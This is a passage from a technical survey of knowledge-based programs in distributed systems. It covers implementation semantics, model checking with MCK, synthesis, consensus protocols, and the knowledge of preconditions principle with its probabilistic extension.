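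Suppose S's protocol is to send the bit only at time 0. In the closest run where S does nothing at time 0, it never sends the bit, since the protocol prescribes no later message. R would never receive the bit, so the test fails and S should send. At every later time S already does nothing, so the closest run is the actual one, in which the bit arrives. The test passes and S should do nothing. The protocol therefore implements the program with one message, whereas the acknowledgment program needs ten and the receipt program five.

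No implementation sends a second message on this line, because R would receive the bit without it. But the program has many implementations, because it does not set a deadline for sending the bit. One waits until time 1,000 to send it. Until then, S does nothing and believes that R will eventually get the bit, because the protocol has S send it later.

Whether a protocol implements the program can also depend on instructions it never uses. Suppose S sends the bit if it has not sent any message before. This protocol produces exactly the same runs as sending at time 0. But if S did nothing in round 1, it would send the bit in round 2, so R would still receive it. The test therefore passes at time 0, which means S should not send then, so the protocol does not implement the program. An engineer might well prefer this protocol because it recovers from a missed round, even though that is what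 disqualifies it.

The same effect appears in what Halpern and Moses call the procrastinator's paradox. Suppose the line may lose messages, but a message that S sends infinitely often eventually arrives, and R never replies. S must then keep sending forever. If its protocol is to send in every round, skipping one message makes no difference, so the test passes every time and S should never send. Similarly, someone who only has to wash the dishes eventually can always put it off for another day. Halpern and Moses find a protocol that does implement the program. S sends at time 0, and afterwards sends only if it sent in the previous round. It still sends in every round, but skipping one message would now mean never sending again, so every message matters. They add that people are unlikely to believe someone is really following such a protocol.

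A test of what R believes may need to specify that the belief is true. Suppose S should stop once R would eventually believe the bit's true value without a further message. If messages take at most five rounds, S can send the bit at time 0 if it is 0, and send nothing if it is 1. R treats silence until time 5 as a sign that the bit is 1. If the bit is 0 and S sent nothing, R would falsely believe that it is 1, so the test fails and S has to send the bit. If the test required only that R would believe some value, it would pass here, and the program would not require the message that keeps R from being misled. This distinction does not arise for tests of knowledge, because nobody can know something false.

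Halpern and Moses describe their work as a "proof of concept" and say that more examples are needed to test their choices of rank and closeness. These choices can matter because whether a protocol implements the program sometimes depends on what R would believe in a situation that the protocol never produces.

### Tests that need not detect all knowledge

The sender's original program fails because S knows from the start that it will send the bit. Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Moses (1998), in *Knowledge and the Logic of Local Propositions*, avoid the problem by weakening the knowledge operator. Baukus and van der Meyden, in *A Knowledge Based Analysis of Cache Coherence*, explain a version that replaces Kp with a proposition, kp. The truth of kp must depend only on the agent's local state, and p must be true whenever kp is. The agent then knows p whenever kp is true, but kp may be false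 even when the agent knows p.

On the five-round line, we can let k(R will eventually receive the bit) mean "S has already sent the bit". This proposition depends only on S's local state, if S records what it sends, and R receives every bit that S has sent. It is false at time 0, although S knows then that the bit will arrive. The program therefore has S send the bit at time 0 and stop from the next round on, so S sends one message. This interpretation uses no counterfactuals and no runs outside the protocol. The program also recovers from a missed round.

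But we could also let the proposition be false at all times. It would still meet both conditions, and S would send the bit forever. Setting every test to false turns any knowledge-based program into a standard program, so every program has an implementation, though possibly a useless one. The original program required S to stop as soon as it knew that the bit would arrive, while the weaker one lets S continue for as long as the designer likes.

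This loss is acceptable when a failure to detect knowledge only causes a delay. Baukus and van der Meyden apply the idea to computers in which each of several processors has a cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of data from the main memory. A cache may answer a read request from its own copy if it knows that the copy is up to date. Otherwise, it has to fetch the data over a shared connection. If its test fails to recognize a valid copy, the cache fetches data it already has, but it never supplies a wrong value. Baukus and van der Meyden prove that every implementation of their program keeps the caches consistent, and show that three existing protocols implement it. Using a model checker, a tool that automatically verifies properties of a system, they found that some of these protocols do not use all the information available to them. The analysis also suggested a possible improvement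 to one protocol, called Synapse.

### The robot under each approach

The choice of approach can matter a lot for the robot on the track when its local state is only its current reading. The narrow protocol halts at a reading of 3 and the wide protocol halts at 3, 4 and 5, but both implement the robot's program, "if K(the position is 2, 3 or 4), halt".

Re-evaluation starts with every position reachable, so a reading of 4 or 5 does not guarantee that the robot is in the goal. The robot therefore halts only at a reading of 3. Evaluating the program again in the resulting system produces the same system, so the procedure selects the narrow protocol, under which the robot can drive through the goal and never stop.

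The bounds establish that the robot halts at a reading of 3 and that it can reach position 4. They do not determine whether it halts at readings of 4 and 5, and so whether it can move past position 4. Replacing knowledge with belief does not resolve this, because the program contains no counterfactual and both protocols still implement it.

A robot that never halts is a third implementation if the test may miss some of the robot's knowledge and only has to be false whenever the robot is outside the goal. Any test that meets the two conditions still prevents the robot from halting outside the goal. But none of these approaches guarantees that the robot halts, whereas giving it a clock does.

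## Finding an implementation by computer, and what it costs

Giving the agents a clock and limiting the tests to the present usually guarantees that a knowledge-based program has exactly one implementation, but the designer still has to find it. For the robot on the track, a short table was enough. With several agents and many possible failures, there are soon too many cases to work through by hand, and the designer can easily overlook something an agent could have deduced.

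Several computer methods use MCK, a model checker for the logic of knowledge that Gammie and van der Meyden presented in 2004. MCK takes a finite description of the environment, the agents and their protocols, and determines whether a given formula about knowledge and time holds in every run. The user marks the variables each agent observes and chooses whether the agent's local state retains only the latest observation, the latest observation and the time, or all observations so far.

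### Guessing a condition and checking it

Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden (2010), in *Epistemic Model Checking for Knowledge-Based Program Implementation*, describe a method in which a person proposes conditions and MCK looks for mistakes in them:

1. Replace each knowledge test Kp by a new local variable v, and add instructions that set v using only what the agent has observed. The result is a standard program.
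2. Have MCK check, in the system that this standard program generates, that v is true exactly when Kp is true, at each time when the program uses the test.
3. If the check fails, MCK produces a run in which v and Kp differ. Work out what the agent knows in that run, and why.
4. Correct the instructions for v and return to step 2.

Once every variable passes, the standard program is a de facto implementation, because it acts as the knowledge-based program prescribes in the system that the standard program generates. The method is meant for programs that stop after a fixed number of steps. If a program runs forever and its agents have perfect recall, no algorithm can check in general that v and Kp agree at all times.

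Their example is anonymous broadcast, based on David Chaum's dining cryptographers protocol. Three agents sit in a circle, and each pair shares a secret random bit. Each agent adds its two secret bits to a bit of its own and announces whether the sum is even (0) or odd (1). When we add the three announcements in the same way, every secret bit occurs twice and cancels, which leaves the sum of the agents' own bits. If one agent contributes 1 and the others contribute 0, everyone sees the result 1, but the other two cannot tell who contributed the 1.

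Two agents who send at the same moment spoil each other's messages, so a longer version of the protocol has two phases. There are three slots, each with room for a one-bit message. In the reservation phase, the agents run one round per slot, and an agent contributes 1 in the round for the slot it wants. In the transmission phase, they again run one round per slot, and each agent follows this rule:

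**If you asked for this slot and do not know that another agent asked for it too, send your message; otherwise contribute 0.**

The program also makes each agent record whether it knows that someone else is sending a 0 or a 1, and whether it knows that the others have received its message. The agents have perfect recall and the tests concern the present, so the program has only one possible behavior.

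The first guess was correct. MCK confirmed that an agent knows of a conflict in its slot exactly when it asked for the slot and sees a reservation result of 0, which means another agent's request canceled its own. But MCK refuted a claim from earlier descriptions of the protocol, that agents always discover a conflict in one phase or the other. Suppose all three agents ask for slot 2 and have the message 1. The reservation and transmission results are both 1, just as if one agent had been alone in the slot, so none of them discovers the conflict. Herbivore, a system built on this protocol, adds a checksum to each message, which would reveal most collisions between longer messages, but not a collision between three identical ones.

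The next condition, under which an agent knows that exactly one agent has asked for a slot, took three attempts to find. The reservation result for the slot must be 1, but this is not enough, because three requests also give 1. The table shows what Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden added at each attempt.

| The slot's result is 1, and | Counterexample from MCK | How agent 1 knows that there is only one request |
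|---|---|---|
| another slot's result is also 1 | agents 1 and 3 ask for slot 3, agent 2 for slot 1 | its own slot's result is 0, so one other agent asked for that slot, which leaves only one for slot 1 |
| as above, or the agent asked for a different slot, whose result is 0 | only agent 3 asks for a slot | it did not ask for the slot itself, so there cannot be three requests |
| as above, or the agent did not ask for this slot | none | |

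The last addition covers the one before it, so the final condition is that the slot's result is 1 and that either the agent did not ask for that slot or some other slot's result is also 1.

Receiving a message seemed straightforward after this. An agent should learn another agent's bit if it is not using the slot itself and knows that there is exactly one sender. MCK found a further case, in which an agent learns the others' messages despite a collision. All three agents ask for slot 1, with the messages 1, 1 and 0, so the transmission result is 0. Agent 1 sent a 1, so it knows that there was a collision, and that all three agents were involved because the reservation result was 1. The other two bits must add up to 1, so agent 1 also knows that one of the other agents sent a 1 and the other sent a 0, but not which agent sent which.

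If only agent 1 asks for a slot, both of the others receive its message. But agent 1 does not know that it has succeeded, because it cannot rule out that all three sent the same bit, so it has to resend the message in the next run of the protocol. A more cautious program, in which an agent sends only if it knows that there is no conflict, would be worse here, because a lone agent never knows this and would never send. MCK also confirmed that the finished protocol preserves anonymity, in the sense that an agent learns another agent's message only if it knows that both of the others have the same one.

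Each guess in the table kept the earlier conditions and added a new one. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden point out that the designer can always find a condition to add, at worst a complete description of the run that MCK produced. But they do not claim that this process works for every program. The later variables in their example only record what an agent has learned and do not affect what it sends, so correcting them leaves the set of runs unchanged. If a variable controls an action, correcting it changes the runs, and a condition that passed the check before may now fail.

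### Computing the conditions automatically

In the synchronous case, the computer can do the guessing as well. Huang and van der Meyden extended MCK so that it derives the conditions itself, for programs that have no tests about other times and stop after a fixed number of steps. For agents that have a clock and see only their current observation, the procedure starts with the set S₀ of possible initial states and repeats two steps for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

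1. Evaluate each test that the program uses at time k. An agent with a given observation knows p if p is true in every state in Sₖ that gives this observation. Write down a condition on the observed variables that is true for exactly the observations where the test passes.
2. Put these conditions in place of the tests and run the program for one step from every state in Sₖ. The states it can reach form the set Sₖ₊₁.

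The first step gives the right results because, with a clock, every counterexample to an agent's knowledge at time k is in Sₖ. For observations that never occur at time k, MCK may let the condition be true or false, whichever makes it shorter. For agents with perfect recall, MCK adds variables that store every earlier observation and applies the same procedure.

The sets Sₖ can be enormous, so MCK stores each one as a binary decision diagram instead of listing its members. A binary decision diagram is a graph that represents a yes-or-no function of many variables, with repeated parts merged. These diagrams are often small, but not guaranteed to be.

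Huang and van der Meyden compared this method on the muddy children puzzle with DEMO, a model checker that lists every state explicitly. DEMO does not produce implementations, but it can solve a closely related problem. With 8 children, DEMO took 9,995 seconds and MCK took 96 with perfect recall. With 9 children, DEMO ran for more than ten hours, while MCK took 8 minutes. With 10 children, MCK took 21 minutes with perfect recall, but only 57 seconds when the children had just a clock and could see a record of the first observations and latest answers, which is all they need.

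Their second example is harder because the facts change over time. Three agents in a ring pass messages in one direction, any of them may crash at any time, and the leader is the highest-numbered agent that has not crashed. News of a crash takes several rounds to travel around the ring, so agents often cannot know who the leader is. Each agent tracks the highest-numbered agent that, as far as it knows, might still be the leader, and tells its neighbor. With a clock, MCK derived the conditions for 10 steps in 36 seconds. With perfect recall, 8 steps took over seven hours, and 9 steps did not finish within ten hours.

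Some of this difficulty is unavoidable. Even for a program of fixed length, finding out whether an agent with perfect recall knows a simple fact can be PSPACE-complete, meaning as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for any PSPACE-complete problem.

This procedure does not work if agents have neither a clock nor a memory. In that case, deciding whether a program has an implementation in a finite environment is also PSPACE-complete. The known algorithm guesses an implementation from an exponentially large set and checks it, and Huang and van der Meyden doubt that this is practical.

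Another way to reason about this case is to put the runs of all protocols into one system. *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2014) does this by making each agent's strategy part of the global state. A formula can then refer to what an agent could work out from its local state and everyone's strategies. Only runs of the current joint protocol are compatible with those strategies, so this is what the agent knows in that protocol's own system. One can therefore write a formula that is true exactly where the agents are following an implementation. Checking formulas of the full logic can take exponential memory, but polynomial memory is enough for some useful parts of it.

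### Starting from a specification

A knowledge-based program specifies which action an agent takes given what it knows. In *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications*, van der Meyden and Vardi start instead from any formula about knowledge and time, which need not specify actions, and ask whether some protocol makes it true in every run. They assume a finite environment and an agent with perfect recall and a clock.

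One of their examples is a switch with an unreliable light. The light is never on when the switch is off, but it may be off when the switch is on. The agent sees only the light. In each round the agent can flip the switch or leave it alone, but a switch left on may turn itself off. The specification requires the agent to know at all times whether the switch is on. If the switch is certain to be on at the start, the agent can achieve this by flipping it in every round. The switch is then on at even times and off at odd times, so the agent only has to count. If the switch may start in either position, no protocol works, because the light may be off at time 0, before the agent has had a chance to act.

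The agent in this example gains knowledge of something by controlling it. A procedure that only evaluates knowledge under a given protocol could not discover this strategy, because that requires choosing the actions and working out the resulting knowledge together.

Van der Meyden and Vardi do this with an infinite tree with one node for every finite sequence of observations. Each node's label lists the agent's possible actions there, the states the environment might be in, and, for each of these states, which parts of the specification might be true. Consistency rules ensure that the labels are correct. For example, each state listed at a node must result from a state listed at its parent and an action allowed there. The specification is achievable exactly if some tree meets all the rules. The procedure builds an automaton that accepts only such trees. If the automaton accepts any, the procedure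 finds one that a finite-state machine can generate, and this machine is the protocol.

So the problem is decidable for one agent. The time required is exponential in the size of the environment and doubly exponential in the length ℓ of the specification, meaning that it grows like 2 to the power 2^ℓ. The problem is already that hard when the specification does not mention knowledge and the agent sees everything, so adding knowledge does not make the worst case harder.

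The same procedure can find implementations of knowledge-based programs. The designer only has to write the program as a specification requiring that, at every point, each test is true if and only if the agent may take the corresponding action next. For a single agent with perfect recall, we can therefore decide whether a program has an implementation even if its tests concern the future. One such program, the "never" program for setting a bit, has no implementation.

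The finite protocol that the procedure returns may store less information than the specification seems to require. The agent with the switch can follow its protocol, "always flip", without any memory. If we take its local state to be the state of this one-state machine, the agent behaves as if it knows whether the switch is on, but it does not know this, because the machine is in the same state at even and odd times. This is harmless if only the behavior matters, but not in the paper's other example, where the controller for a nuclear reactor must know when radiation is critical so that it can inform an operator. The remedy is to add actions by which the agent reports what it knows, and to require in the specification that the reports are correct. A finite protocol can meet this requirement only if its states carry the information.

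With two or more agents, no algorithm can decide in general whether a specification is achievable. Pnueli and Rosner had already proved this for specifications that don't mention knowledge, when two agents each see a different part of the environment. The problem is decidable if agents communicate only by broadcast. It is also decidable if the agents form a hierarchy, in which each agent observes at least as much as the next, but only for specifications that never require an agent to be ignorant of something. This restriction excludes the translation of a knowledge-based program, which says that an agent acts if and only if it knows some fact, and so requires the agent not to know that fact whenever it does not act.

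In this synchronous setting, a program whose tests concern only the present always has an implementation, but no algorithm can decide in general whether it has a finite-memory implementation when several agents have perfect recall. Van der Meyden's procedure finds a finite implementation whenever one exists, but it cannot always determine that none exists.

### A test on fault-tolerant agreement

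The largest recent application concerns Byzantine agreement, a standard problem in distributed computing. Each of n agents starts with a preferred value, and up to t of them may be faulty. The non-faulty agents must all decide on the same value, which some agent must have preferred at the start. They must decide in the same round in the simultaneous version of the problem, but may decide at different times in the eventual version.

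Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden (2025), in *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols*, used MCK to check whether published protocols decide as early as they could. Earlier analyses mostly assumed that agents send each other everything they know in every round. This gives the earliest possible decisions, but the messages and memory can grow exponentially, and for some kinds of failure the agents would have to solve intractable problems in each round. Alpturer and colleagues instead fixed what the agents send and remember, which they call the information exchange, and looked for the earliest decision that this information allows.

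A simultaneous decision requires a form of common knowledge, for the same reason as the generals' simultaneous attack. Because agents may not know whether they are faulty themselves, the program uses a weaker notion. An agent believes p, in this sense, if it knows that p is true unless the agent itself is faulty. Common belief relates to this notion as common knowledge relates to knowledge. The program for the simultaneous version is:

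**Do nothing until, for some value v, you believe that it is common belief among the non-faulty agents that someone started with v. Then decide on the smallest such v.**

For any given information exchange, the implementation of this program decides at least as early as any other correct protocol with the same starting values and failures. A published protocol that decides later therefore leaves some of the exchanged information unused.

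The study covers two kinds of failure. An agent that crashes sends only some of its messages in that round and none afterwards. An agent with sending omissions may fail to send any of its messages, but still receives those of others. For the simultaneous version, Alpturer and colleagues modeled four information exchanges:

- In FloodSet, a textbook protocol, each agent broadcasts all the values it has seen, and decides after t + 1 rounds.
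- In the counting version, each agent also remembers how many messages it received in the latest round.
- In the difference version, it remembers the previous count as well.
- In a protocol by Dwork and Moses, agents exchange information about which agents have failed, and use it to work out when everyone must have the same values.

MCK found that FloodSet can be slower than necessary. With three agents, of which up to two may crash, FloodSet waits for three rounds, but two are enough. In general, with n agents, of which up to t may crash, n − 1 rounds are enough if t is at least n − 1, meaning that the designer allows for the failure of all agents or all but one. If no agent crashes in one of these rounds, all remaining agents have seen the same values by the end of it. Otherwise, at least one agent crashes in each round, which leaves at most one agent, so no disagreement is possible. If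 t is smaller, FloodSet's rule of t + 1 rounds is already the best possible.

Counting messages helps in one more case. An agent always receives its own message, so if it receives no others it knows that everyone else has crashed, and it can decide at once. The MCK runs showed no other gain from counting. Even an agent that receives only two messages has to wait as long as it would under the improved FloodSet rule. Remembering the previous count allows earlier decisions in the eventual version of the problem, but the MCK runs showed no benefit in the simultaneous version. Alpturer and colleagues report that they have since proved the results about FloodSet and both kinds of counting for any number of agents.

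For the eventual version, they used a program without common belief:

**If you started with 0 or know that some agent has just decided on 0, decide on 0. Otherwise, if you know that no agent is now deciding on 0, decide on 1. Otherwise do nothing.**

MCK derived implementations for two information exchanges. In the smaller one, agents only announce their decisions, so an agent that hears of no 0 must wait until time t + 1 to decide on 1. In the larger one, undecided agents that started with 1 also report this in every round. An agent can then decide on 1 at time m if it has just received more than n − m such reports. If another agent were deciding on 0 at that time without this agent having heard of a 0, the 0 would have passed through m other agents, one in each round, and none of them would still be reporting a 1.

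The table gives some running times for the simultaneous version with crash failures and two possible values. "Check" means that MCK tested a condition it was given, and "derive" means that it found the condition itself. Alpturer and colleagues stopped any computation that reached 10 minutes.

| Agents | Maximum faulty | FloodSet, check | FloodSet, derive | Counting, check | Counting, derive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
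| 3 | 3 | 0.3 s | 1.4 s | 0.5 s | 4.5 s |
| 4 | 2 | 2.1 s | 8.2 s | 23 s | 2 min 1 s |
| 4 | 4 | 3.3 s | 5 min 40 s | 28 s | stopped |
| 5 | 2 | 35 s | 2 min 42 s | stopped | stopped |
| 5 | 5 | 1 min 12 s | stopped | stopped | stopped |
| 6 | 1 | 1 min 13 s | stopped | stopped | stopped |
| 6 | 2 | stopped | stopped | stopped | stopped |

Adding one counter to each agent reduced the largest number of agents from six to four. The difference version took 4 to 5 minutes with three agents and did not finish with four, and the Dwork and Moses protocol did not finish even with three. For the eventual version, MCK derived implementations for three agents with the smaller information exchange and for two agents with the larger. More time would not have helped much, since many of the stopped computations had run for up to two days in earlier trials without finishing.

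Alpturer and colleagues call this scaling disappointing. Every round has n(n − 1) messages, and binary decision diagrams tend to handle only 100 to 200 yes-or-no variables. A method based on satisfiability solvers usually scales better, but it can't handle common belief. It can check that agents agree, decide together and choose a valid value. This took about two minutes for the Dwork–Moses protocol with five agents and four possible faults. Verifying that the protocol is correct was therefore much easier than finding out whether it uses all its information.

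They suggest using the tools in sequence. The designer uses MCK to derive the conditions for the smallest cases, guesses a general rule from them, checks it on slightly larger cases, and proves it by hand. They also note that MCK was still the only model checker that could derive implementations of knowledge-based programs.

### The price of removing the tests

All these methods replace the knowledge tests with conditions on the local state before the system runs. A designer could instead leave the tests in the program and have the agent evaluate them as it runs. Jérôme Lang and Bruno Zanuttini studied this for a single agent planning under partial observability, and took it further with Abdallah Saffidine and François Schwarzentruber in *Knowledge-based programs as succinct policies for partially observable domains* (2020). They compare knowledge-based programs with ordinary policies, whose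 branches depend directly on the agent's observations. The two can express the same behavior, but a knowledge-based program can be far shorter.

Suppose a door has ten hidden switches, each of which is up or down. A robot hears a fixed number of true clues, such as "switch 1 is up or switch 2 is up", each of which mentions at most four switches. It then has to follow this program:

**If K(switch 1 is up), open the door; otherwise call for help.**

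If the second clue is "switch 1 is up or switch 2 is down", the robot should open the door, although neither clue would have been enough alone. The program stays the same length however many switches and clues there are, but an ordinary policy that lists what to do after each sequence of clues quickly becomes very long. There are 3,360 possible clues that mention exactly four of the ten switches, so there are about 38 billion possible sequences of three such clues.

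A cleverer policy could treat many sequences alike, but this can help only to a limited extent. Take any set of clauses with three variables each, none of them switch 1, and add "or switch 1 is up" to every clause. The new clauses can all be true together, so the robot might hear them as clues. They imply that switch 1 is up exactly when no assignment makes all the original clauses true. A robot that always acts correctly therefore solves the satisfiability problem for such clauses, which is NP-complete. If every number of switches had a policy whose size and running time were polynomial in that number, these policies would give polynomial-size circuits for the problem. Most complexity theorists believe that such circuits do not exist.

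The designer therefore has three choices, each with a drawback. An ordinary policy can be fast, but may have to be exponentially large. A knowledge-based program is small, but the robot has to reason about all the settings that fit its clues each time it reaches a test. It can store these settings, of which there may be 2ⁿ with n switches, or it can store the clues and run a satisfiability solver. The third choice, as in the cache protocols, is to test a quick condition that misses some of what the robot knows, so the robot sometimes calls for help when it doesn't need to.

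Knowledge-based programs are also harder to verify. We can show that an ordinary policy without loops may fail to reach its goal by finding one bad run and checking it step by step. For a knowledge-based program, we also have to confirm the result of each test in the run, which means searching through all the hidden settings that the robot considered possible.

This makes a difference when, for example, the robot can see only some of the switches and the program opens a trapdoor if the robot knows that a certain formula about the switches is false. The trapdoor stays shut in every run exactly if, for every setting of the visible switches, some setting of the hidden ones makes the formula true. Deciding whether statements of this form are true is complete for the class Π₂ᵖ, which most theorists believe to be harder than NP. Verifying any loop-free program of this kind is also in Π₂ᵖ.

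Loops make verification harder still. To follow an ordinary finite-state policy through a loop, a verifier only has to track the current state of the world and of the policy. For a knowledge-based program, it also has to track every switch setting the robot considers possible, which can take memory exponential in the number of switches.

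## What any correct controller must know when it acts

The methods for finding an implementation start from a program with knowledge tests, which a trained controller doesn't have. But a requirement on what a controller does can still imply something about what it knows, even if its designer never thought about knowledge. If a controller takes an action only when some fact holds, and its local state determines whether it takes that action, then it knows the fact whenever it takes that action. Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, calls this the knowledge of preconditions principle.

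### The principle and its proof

A fact p is a necessary condition for an action in a given system if p is true at every point where the agent takes the action. The local state settles the action if, at any two points where the agent has the same local state, it takes the action at both or at neither. Moses calls such an action "conscious", but the term implies nothing about awareness. If an agent follows a deterministic protocol and moves in every round, all its actions are conscious. The principle is then:

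**If p is a necessary condition for an action, and the agent's local state settles the action, then Kp is also a necessary condition for the action.**

To prove it, suppose the agent takes the action at some point, and consider any point where it has the same local state. The local state determines the action, so the agent takes it there too, and p must be true there because p is a necessary condition for the action. Thus p is true at every point the agent cannot tell from the original one, so Kp holds at the original point by definition.

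The proof holds however the controller is built, whether as a ten-line program, a circuit or a neural network with billions of weights. The agent doesn't need a clock, perfect recall or the ability to compute what it knows.

Moses illustrates the principle with a cash machine that may pay out only if the customer's account has enough funds. Alice has enough money, but the machine has lost its connection to the bank, so it refuses to pay her. Its local state would be the same if her account were empty, so a machine that paid her in this state would also pay a customer without funds. The bank's rule concerns only accounts and payouts, but a machine can obey it only by knowing, at each payout, that the account has enough funds.

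The principle can therefore show that a task is impossible. *A Sufficient Condition for Gaining Belief in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems* (2023) recommends using it this way. If the machine has no information about accounts while the line is down, no program or amount of training can make it pay Alice and still obey the rule. The bank would have to change the setting. For example, it could hold 50 dollars of every customer's money in reserve for when the line is down, so the machine would know that any account can cover a 50-dollar payout.

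An agent may be able to obtain the required knowledge in many ways. In another of Moses's examples, four agents in a line each have a number, and the agent at one end must print the largest, which is 100. If each agent passes on the larger of its own number and the one it has received, the last agent knows the answer after receiving one message. If no number can exceed 100, it knows the answer as soon as it sees 100. With a clock and a suitable protocol, it can also infer from silence that no larger number is coming. But if there might be a fifth agent, even seeing all four numbers may not be enough. In each of these settings, a correct agent knows the maximum when it prints it.

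The principle needs a small change if the machine can malfunction, because a broken machine might pay out in any local state. The bank can then only require that a working machine never pays from an empty account. When a working machine pays, it knows that if it is working, the account has funds. The program for simultaneous agreement tests for the same weaker notion, called belief. *Communication Modalities* (2024) points out that such belief may be achievable where knowledge is not, and that it leads correct agents to the same actions.

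### Coordinated actions

When agents coordinate, we can apply the principle repeatedly. Suppose the machine pays only if the account had funds when the customer asked, and a clerk may post a receipt only after the machine has paid. If the machine remembers paying, it still knows about the funds when the clerk posts the receipt. The machine's knowledge is a necessary condition for the clerk's action, so the clerk must know that the machine knows that the account had funds. Moses proves that if each of k agents may act only after the one before, the last agent needs k nested layers of knowledge.

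If two actions can only happen together, they require infinitely many layers of knowledge. Suppose Alice and Bob may fire only at the same moment, and only after one of them has received a signal. Alice must know about the signal when she fires. Since Bob fires only when Alice does, her knowledge is also a necessary condition for his action, so he must know that she knows. The same argument then applies to Alice again, and so on, so the signal must be common knowledge. They cannot attain common knowledge over a line that may lose any message, for the same reason that the two generals cannot.

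### Controllers that choose at random

Some trained controllers compute a probability for each action and then pick one at random. Their local state does not determine which action they take, so the proof does not apply to them as it stands. Whether its conclusion still holds depends on the fact in question.

Suppose that in certain local states the cash machine pays with probability 1/2 and otherwise prompts the customer to try again. The bank's rule still forbids any payout from an empty account. If the account could be empty in one of these states, the machine would still pay with probability 1/2 when it was, and so would break the rule in some run. A machine that obeys the rule must therefore know in each of these states that the account has funds, even in runs where it doesn't pay.

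This argument works because the balance is settled before the machine makes its random choice, and because the choice is independent of the balance given the local state. Independence would fail if the machine's random numbers came from a faulty chip whose output depended on the balance. The machine could then obey the rule without knowing about the funds. But the chip would be acting as a sensor whose output the model has left out of the local state. If we add that output, the machine does know about the funds.

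The principle fails for facts about the choice. "The machine pays in this round" is true whenever the machine pays. But its local state just before the choice is the same whether or not it goes on to pay, so it does not know that it will pay. The same problem can arise with facts about the future that depend on the choice, such as "the customer will leave with cash". If the machine picks a random number in one round, stores it and acts on it in the next, its local state determines the action before it acts, so it knows when it is about to pay.

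A similar difficulty arises in asynchronous systems, where an agent may not get a turn in every round. Its local state can then determine what it will do next but not when. Moses notes that his theorem, as stated, does not cover such systems, although variants of it do.

### From knowledge to degrees of belief

Many tasks require only that an action succeed with high probability. *Probably Approximately Knowing* (Zamir and Moses, 2020) extends the principle to such tasks. It assigns a probability to each initial state and to each random step by an agent or the environment, so every run has a probability. An agent's degree of belief in p is the probability that p holds, given the agent's local state. As with knowledge, we can ascribe this belief to a machine that never computes it.

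Their theorem requires p to be independent of the action in each local state. For an action a and a local state s, this means:

**P(p and a, given s) = P(p, given s) × P(a, given s)**

Zamir and Moses prove that this condition holds if the local state settles the action, or if p depends only on what has happened so far. The theorem is then:

**The probability that p holds when the agent acts equals the agent's average degree of belief in p when it acts.**

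The average covers all runs in which the agent takes the action, weighted by their probabilities. The theorem follows from grouping these runs by the agent's local state when it acts. Under the independence condition, once the local state is given, learning that the agent acts does not change the probability of p. In each group, p therefore holds with a probability equal to the agent's degree of belief in p, and averaging over the groups gives the theorem.

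Zamir and Moses illustrate this with a version of the firing problem in which Bob must fire in at least 95% of the cases where Alice does. The line loses each message with probability 0.1, independently of the others. If Alice has the signal, she sends Bob two messages in round 1 and fires in round 3, whatever happens in between. Bob fires with her if at least one of her messages arrives, which happens with probability 0.99. In round 2 he tells her whether he will fire, but the line may lose this reply.

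| Alice receives | Share of her firings | Her belief that Bob is firing | Share × belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.891 | 1 | 0.891 |
| nothing | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.099 |
| "no" | 0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.99 |

When Alice fires, her average belief that Bob is firing is 0.99, which is also the probability that he fires when she does. In 0.9% of her firings she has received a "no" and is certain that she is firing alone, yet the protocol meets the requirement. If she did not fire after a "no", the probability that Bob fires when she does would rise to 0.99/0.991, or about 0.999.

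If p holds every time the agent acts, the agent's average belief is 1, so its belief must be 1 each time. Every run in the model has a positive probability, so a belief of 1 amounts to knowledge. The original principle therefore follows, and it covers random choices as long as the independence condition holds.

Now suppose that p holds in 99% of acts. Let f be the share of acts in which the agent's belief is below 0.9. Belief is at most 1 in the other acts, so if f is above 0, the average belief is less than 0.9f + (1 − f), or 1 − 0.1f. The average is 0.99, so f is less than 0.1. The agent's belief is therefore at least 0.9 in at least 90% of its acts.

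In general, if p holds in at least 1 − δε of acts, the agent's belief in p is at least 1 − ε in at least 1 − δ of them. Zamir and Moses say that such an agent "probably approximately" knows p. With the same 99%, belief is also at least 0.5 in at least 98% of acts. If p holds in 99.99% of acts, belief is at least 0.99 in at least 99% of them.

The model is finite and synchronous, and the agent may take the action only once per run, although we can get around this last restriction by treating the action at each time as a different action. The model also requires a probability for everything that is uncertain. Without a probability that Alice starts with the signal, Bob would have no definite degree of belief about whether she is firing if he received no message from her. The usual remedy is to fix all such unknowns in advance, as if an adversary had chosen them, and analyze each case separately.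 *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) instead assigns probabilities from the adversary's point of view.

### Acting only above a threshold

A designer who wants p to hold at least 95% of the time when an agent acts could allow the agent to act only when its belief in p is at least 0.95. Under the independence condition, this is enough, because an average of numbers that are all at least 0.95 is also at least 0.95.

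Without independence, it can fail. Suppose the cash machine pays or refuses with probability 1/2 each, and let p be "the machine refuses in this round". Whenever the machine pays, its belief in p just before the choice is 1/2, which meets a threshold of 0.5, even though p is false.

The agent's belief need not reach the threshold every time it acts either, since only the average matters. It must reach 0.95 in at least one of the agent's acts, but such acts can be as rare as we like. Zamir and Moses prove this with a construction that we can adapt to the cash machine. Suppose that 95% of customers have funds and the machine pays everyone. Then 95% of payouts go to accounts with funds, which meets the overall requirement. For 1% of customers, all of whom have funds, the bank sends a confirmation before the machine pays, so the machine is certain. Of every 99 customers without a confirmation,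 94 have funds on average, so the machine's belief is about 0.949, just below the threshold. Its belief therefore reaches 0.95 in only 1% of payouts.

A requirement on the overall success rate therefore allows an agent to act occasionally when it is certain to fail, as Alice does after a "no". This is unacceptable for some tasks. Zamir and Moses give the example of a judge who may convict only if she believes beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant is guilty. A rule that 99% of convicted defendants must be guilty would be weaker, because it would let her convict a few people she believed to be innocent. To prevent this, a designer has to apply the belief threshold to every act.

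### What the principle leaves open

The principle does not require an agent to act when it knows that it is allowed to. A cash machine that never pays anyone obeys the bank's rule, and a robot that never halts on the track meets the requirement not to halt outside positions 2, 3 and 4. The program "if K(the position is 2, 3 or 4), halt" is stronger because it also requires the robot to halt whenever it has this knowledge.

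What the robot knows at a given reading depends on its protocol, so the designer cannot use the principle to derive a fixed list of readings at which the robot may halt.

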